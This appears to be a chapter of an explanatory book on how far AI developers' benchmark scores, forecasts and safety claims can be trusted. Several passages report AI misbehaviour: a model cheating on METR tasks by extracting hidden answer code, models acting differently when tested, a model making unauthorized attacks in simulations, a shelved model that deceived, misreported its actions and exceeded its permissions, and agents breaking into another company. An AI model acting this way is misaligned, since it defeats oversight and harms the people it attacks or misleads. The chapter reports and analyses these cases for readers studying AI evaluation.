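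GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best published score had risen by only 6 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, in the previous six months. Good guesses may explain some of the 31, but the total is suspicious, like Mendel's 399 hybrids, because the test should have made so many successes very unlikely.

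OpenAI had little obvious reason to want this result for its own model, which makes the admission credible. Its findings about Claude and Gemini deserve more caution because they are competing models, but OpenAI published examples of the prompts and answers, so others can try to reproduce the findings. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

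### Many private versions and one published score

Developers often have several versions of a new model and must choose one to release. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, lets them test the versions on the public first. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. A formula turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time.

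In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had privately tested 10. Developers could see how each version performed, and they did not have to publish the ratings of versions they dropped.

This is the same problem as Ruth's hidden trials, because the highest of several ratings is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One received 1069 points and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

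LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap was only noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher rating benefits from the noise. A margin of 20 points means a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would look about 20 points better than it was. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53 per cent of contests, but that lead can move it up several places when the top models are close together.

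The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is in practice. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 versions added about 50 points, although they say in a summary box that 10 versions add about 100. LMArena reasonably objects that such figures depend mainly on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

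LMArena also says that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. This should be true of the part of the advantage that is due to luck, because votes cast after the developer chooses a version are a new held-out test of that choice. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still allow developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. If they release one, its rating is considered preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

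The operators add that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument resembles Chen's defence of searching through investment strategies. It is reasonable, but the version that wins the most votes may not be the best at anything else. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators' complaint that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. New votes would not correct such a rating, because the model did please the voters.

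The operators' first response disappointed Willison because it didn't address the ratings that developers never publish. Readers who saw twenty-six mediocre ratings would learn something about how reliably a company builds good models. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every rating permanently, like a register of trials, but the 2026 rules don't require this.

### Choosing the benchmark

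A developer with results from dozens of tests can also decide which ones to put first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of a new model, mentions three benchmarks in its opening paragraph, on which the model scored 98, 99.9 and 100 per cent. A table further down shows that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions (65.0 per cent to 57.2), and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests (65.7 points to 61.2).

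OpenAI therefore disclosed the less favourable results, and a careful reader can find them. The choice matters most to people who read only the opening or a news report based on it.

OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have encountered these vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version from ones discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, a result that isn't in the opening paragraph. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 per cent to 5.5. The newer tasks may be harder, so the drops don't prove that either model had remembered answers. But Astra's 39 per cent is closer to a novel prediction than its 100 per cent.

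Astra has the best score in all eight rows of the table for tests labelled "internal". In four of those rows, the only other model is GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals beat Astra in five of the rows for tests not labelled "internal". The company may be good at writing tests for the abilities it was trying to improve, or it may have been more likely to report tests that Astra did well on.

Private test questions are much less likely than published ones to end up in training data, which is why OpenAI recommended private tests after its SWE-bench audit. But outsiders can't examine them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked up Astra's internal test for made-up answers in the model's technical documentation. They found "barely any details about the evaluation" and couldn't learn how many questions it contained.

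### The testing set-up

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the questions and determines which tools it can use and what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, has shown how much the harness can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, uses one standard harness so that every model plays under the same conditions.

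OpenAI thought this harness held its models back. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead. OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because its products use them.

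When GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation tested it both ways on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
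| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected the score more than any change in effort did. It also reduced the cost of the test, from about $26,000 for the score of 62.7 per cent to about $19,000 for the score of 99.9 per cent.

Both scores are genuine, and ARC Prize, an independent organization, ran both tests and published the results. In its view, the score from the standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the other score shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software may reasonably care more about the second score.

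Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead readers. OpenAI's announcement listed 99.9 per cent for Astra beside 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, but both lower scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI noted in a footnote that Astra had used different settings, but not that the other models had used the standard ones. TNW, which admits that its own early coverage made the same comparison, gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 for Astra and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the same conditions, Astra improved on its predecessor by about 55 points, a large gain but smaller than the 92 points the announcement suggested.

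The comparison with Claude is even less certain. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of the benchmark using a harness that Nvidia built. So we can't infer from the scores of 99.9 and 30.2 which model would do better if each had the software that suited it best.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, faced this problem when it set out to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

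METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and when it counted them as successes, to over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the highest figure to nearly seven working weeks and says the lowest put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

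The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester ignores the four attempts. Depending on the rule, the same behaviour could put these tasks beyond the time horizon, within it or right on it.

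Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Ignoring those attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve, and then leaving them out makes it look more capable than it is. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. For most purposes, METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems the safest, if the tester can recognize cheating.

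METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It judged that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The case shows how much a developer could gain by picking a flattering rule, although no developer did so here. A company could have published only the 270-hour figure without inventing any results.

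Developers sometimes change how a test is scored. OpenAI noted in footnotes to its announcement that Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark and made three changes to BenchCAD. Such changes may correct real errors, and Anthropic documented them. OpenAI listed Claude's OSWorld scores under the official rules, but for BenchCAD it listed scores that reflected Anthropic's changes.

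### When somebody else runs the test

An independent rerun is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't work equally well against every problem.

| Problem | Would a rerun by an outsider reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Usually not, because the model remembers the answers whoever asks |
| One version chosen from many | New questions or votes remove the luck, but the other versions stay hidden |
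| Favourable choice of benchmark | Only if the outsider runs other tests |
| Favourable set-up | Yes, if the outsider tests every model the same way |
| Favourable scoring rule | Yes, if the outsider can read the model's full attempts |

Epoch AI, a research organization, runs the *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark itself, so readers don't have to rely on developers' figures. But a model that learned the answers in training will also give them when Epoch AI tests it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

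An honest rerun can also differ from a developer's score because it uses a different set of tasks, so a small gap between the two is no sign of dishonesty. Epoch AI, for example, uses only the 484 of the original 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems. A model that solved 400 of the 500, or 80 per cent, could score anything from 79.3 to 82.6 per cent on the smaller set, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it had solved.

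*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two reports took some or all of the scores for other models from elsewhere, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference came from the models or from the way people tested them. Only 8 reports reran the other models under the same set-up.

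No large study seems to have compared developers' scores with independent reruns of the same tests, so we can't say how often the two agree, though they sometimes do. OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index and 67.0 on its coding index, and TNW reports that Artificial Analysis's own tests gave 61 and 67. OpenAI may have copied these figures, in which case the match shows only that it reported them accurately. But it did so even though the general score was unflattering, since Astra did no better on that index than the model it replaced.

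ARC Prize's results are a better example of agreement. In July OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and claimed that its two settings made a large difference. OpenAI had a stake in that claim but did not control the September test, in which ARC Prize compared the two approaches using a newer model and games it had kept private. ARC Prize found a large difference in the same direction.

Other scores have looked less reliable after publication. In 2025, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done worse on a benchmark than the company first suggested. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores in the Astra announcement after publishing it. According to TNW, Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2, while the score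 listed for Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83. Some changes helped rivals, but TNW judged that most favoured Astra.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still settling the version, the harness and the grading. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. If so, many of the differences in its table are too small to be meaningful, including Astra's 0.3-point lead on one coding benchmark and its 0.2-point deficit on another.

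## AI developers' forecasts about their own systems

AI developers forecast what their unfinished models will be able to do, and they usually test those forecasts themselves.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before it finished training the model. One concerned the final loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their losses:

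L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computing that goes into training and c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows, but by less and less. Suppose that C is 1 for the full-sized model, a is 0.2, b is −0.1 and c is 1. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing would have a loss of 1.5, and the full-sized model would have a loss of 1.2.

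OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models, which used no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. This time OpenAI used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing and assumed that

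−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ.

The pass rate is the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem. The left-hand side is 0.69 if the model solves each problem half the time, and 0.11 if it solves each problem nine times in ten. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

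If OpenAI's account of the dates is right, it had little chance to overfit, because it derived the constants from small models before GPT-4's results existed. OpenAI also acknowledged that its forecast missed on the easiest problems. It cited the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of how hard some abilities are to predict, since larger models had tended to do worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

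Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" the HumanEval forecasts, but it named no public register. It measured the loss on its own private code. In its graphs, it set GPT-4's compute to 1, and it withheld the actual amount, along with the model's size and training method. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it the HumanEval problems, but without the smaller models' results they couldn't work out what the forecast should have been. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had registered other forecasts that failed.

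A company can register a forecast without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast's text. When the company later releases the forecast, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The company would also have to say how many forecasts it had registered, because otherwise it could register ten and release only the one that came true.

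OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before training large models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reported that abilities were still difficult to forecast a year later, and called for tests whose results are easier to predict from the scale of training.

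### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company deadlines of September 2026 for an AI that could help with research at an intern's level and March 2028 for a more advanced AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the September target as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

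On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded, "according to our measurements". By an intern it meant a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person a few days. The length of the tasks matches Heaven's description. The human direction is harder to reconcile with "autonomous", though that word may not have been OpenAI's own.

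Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Several of the figures in the announcement measure activity, not success. By mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry out many steps with little supervision) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organization. eWeek points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledges that they had much more computing power.

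The company's success rates bear more directly on its claim. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and the rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60, with help on 33, their success rate would be 60 per cent if all successes count and 27 per cent if only unaided successes count.

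This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition mentions tasks that take a few days, and four to eight hours is at most one working day. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the agents presumably needed more help with the longer tasks.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, excluding the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

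The biggest weakness is that the definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed. A system that "can" carry out research tasks might succeed nineteen times in twenty or one time in five. Readers can't tell what result would have led OpenAI to announce that it had missed its target. Suppose the company was certain to announce success if it had a useful research intern, and had a 50 per cent chance of announcing success if it didn't. The announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2. The figure on interventions is more informative, partly because OpenAI had little to gain by publishing it.

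### Working on the system or on the measurement

OpenAI worked hard to make its forecast come true, and there is nothing wrong with that. A developer may work to meet its own forecast, but it shouldn't loosen the measure of success. Similarly, a bus company that promises fewer late buses may hire more drivers, but it shouldn't change the threshold for lateness from five minutes to ten.

Even when a developer works honestly to make its forecast come true, that effort affects what a success is evidence for. Le Verrier had no control over whether Neptune existed, so its discovery supported his calculations. If OpenAI really has built the AI research intern it set as a target, this mainly supports the view that the company can build what it plans. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI improves in general, because the company may have met its target by taking people and computers away from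 other projects.

OpenAI also used its GPT-4 forecasts to check that training was going well. If the loss had drifted from the predicted curve, engineers would presumably have looked for a fault and fixed it, which makes the eventual match less surprising. OpenAI applied the curve to "properly-trained" models, so it could also have blamed a miss on the training and kept the curve.

OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, so it can be hard to tell whether a higher rate means that the agents have improved. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If researchers assign 60 routine tasks and 40 unusual ones, the agents succeed at 56 out of 100. If researchers learn to assign 90 routine tasks and 10 unusual ones, the same agents succeed at 74. OpenAI reduces this problem by comparing tasks of similar length, and it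 reports that researchers now delegate more high-level work, which should lower the rate. But two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in how well they suit an agent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an internal measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

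Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings overstated Claude's role by the same amount in both months, that wouldn't explain the rise. But a newer model might classify a project as led by Claude when an older one would have classified it as led by a person, so it matters whether the rater changed. Anthropic could test this by asking outsiders to rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

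### Claims that a model is not dangerous

A company that says its model can do something has a reason to keep testing until it finds a success, but one that says its model is safe has a reason to stop early. These incentives matter because developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and promise extra precautions if a model crosses a certain threshold.

Suppose a model below the threshold has a 95 per cent chance of a clean result, meaning that the test finds no dangerous ability. If the test misses a dangerous ability 10 per cent of the time, a clean result favours safety by 9.5 to 1. If the testers give the model poor tools and only a few days, and the miss rate rises to 60 per cent, a clean result favours safety by only 1.6 to 1. The evidence can weaken this much without anyone falsifying anything. A finding of danger from the careless test would still favour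 danger by 8 to 1, because a safe model would produce one only 5 per cent of the time. A preregistered plan would help only if it specified how much effort the testers must make.

A company can also fail to notice harm its systems have already caused. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. During that week, OpenAI could honestly have said that it knew of no such incident.

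GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as the first model it planned to release that met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it must have placed Sol below that threshold. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a critical model as one that could find new security vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI may have placed Sol correctly, because an unreleased model also played a key part in the attack. But a model below the threshold can evidently still help break into a real company.

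The model can also affect the result. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A test that finds no problems may therefore accurately record behaviour that occurs only in tests.

OpenAI also said in its safety overview that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended, and that it was better at staying within its authorized scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version in one kind of situation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so OpenAI's claim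 and the institute's result could both be true. But someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have expected the institute's result.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

Developers sometimes report findings that seem to harm them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, both of which took time and money. The statement was only partly an admission against interest, because a model that can break into secure systems is also an impressive product.

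OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were less flattering. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

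The decision came after months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, and in the same month that Altman had joined calls for slower AI development, so the company had a reason to look careful. It may also have had unstated commercial reasons for the delay. But if it only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen a less embarrassing explanation than a model that misleads its users, so the findings are probably genuine. Neither Rai nor Mint gives figures for how often the model behaved this way.

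As with Ruth's failed barley trials, a problem that a company admits can be strong evidence even if the company hides many others. The admission may also make its favourable findings a little more believable. If OpenAI used the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, readers now know that those tests can lead it to hold back a model. They still don't know how many other models OpenAI released despite similar problems.

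OpenAI also published figures that make its safety restrictions look less impressive. On 7 August it limited work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by using more for other models. Without these figures, readers might have thought the restrictions slowed OpenAI's training much more than they did.

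### Checks by people outside the company

The AI Security Institute recorded and scored its own tests, so OpenAI controlled neither the records nor the scoring. But the institute needed OpenAI to provide the model before its release and switch off the filters. Outsiders who depend on a developer for access can't find problems in models it doesn't share.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three researchers from non-profit organizations examine its records. Two of them worked for METR, which had tried to measure Sol's time horizon. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers spent six days on site over three visits. This was too little time to read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

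In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Evaluators with that much access could watch a model during training and learn about versions that never reach the public.

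The companies did not offer such generous terms at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

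A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work with the company.

| Organization | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview and can withhold some information |
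| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning | Narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models and helps OpenAI to correct their behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

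Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody in the programme could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

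### What the evaluators can see

The evaluators remove some of OpenAI's powers over the evidence more completely than others. They score the results themselves and can run new tests on OpenAI's models, but they still depend partly on its records. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only that run for now. OpenAI can still influence the outcome through how it trains its models, though this is unavoidable for anyone who builds a model.

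OpenAI's choice of which employees evaluators may interview could matter a great deal. Suppose 10 of 200 researchers know about a serious problem. If evaluators interview 15 researchers at random, they have about a 55 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If the company picks the 15, it can leave out all 10 without lying. OpenAI may not intend to do this, and evaluators can ask to speak to other people. Von Arx thinks these conversations are important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

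Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

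Apollo Research has negotiated unusually detailed terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a safety test ended early, and the records didn't settle whether it had, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim.

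Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A refusal is then some evidence of bad news, like Ruth's silence about a finished trial, although OpenAI could also be protecting a trade secret.

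Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. Even if the pilot's six-week review had begun that day, it would not have ended until Christmas. The agreements show what the evaluators are allowed to do, but it is too early to judge the agreements by what the evaluators find.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. But the first evaluator it chose to work inside Anthropic was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it helps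 businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits if they trust AI models.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. If developers paid into a common fund that chose the evaluators, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its client. When the developer pays directly, the evaluator has the same reason to be gentle as a contractor hired by Ruth's company. Non-profits have the same problem if they rely on a few AI companies for money or access.

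Goodfire is helping OpenAI find and correct faults during training, so if it later reports that a model is well aligned, it will partly be judging its own work. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat its findings more like OpenAI's own than like METR's or Apollo's.

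### Checks that don't depend on the company's consent

The evaluators' work at OpenAI depends on agreements with the company. OpenAI cites its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large AI companies signed in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement or offer narrower access next time.

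Courts can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI would have no say over the state's conclusions, and in a civil case the state can usually request internal documents. But Bonta wants to win, so he has a reason to count as many incidents as he can, while OpenAI has the opposite motive. His figure needs the same scrutiny as a company's claim that its model is safe.

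Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal requirement would make it harder for developers to avoid further audits after an unfavourable one. It would do less to make the audits independent if developers could still choose their auditors, pay them directly and decide which employees the auditors may interview.
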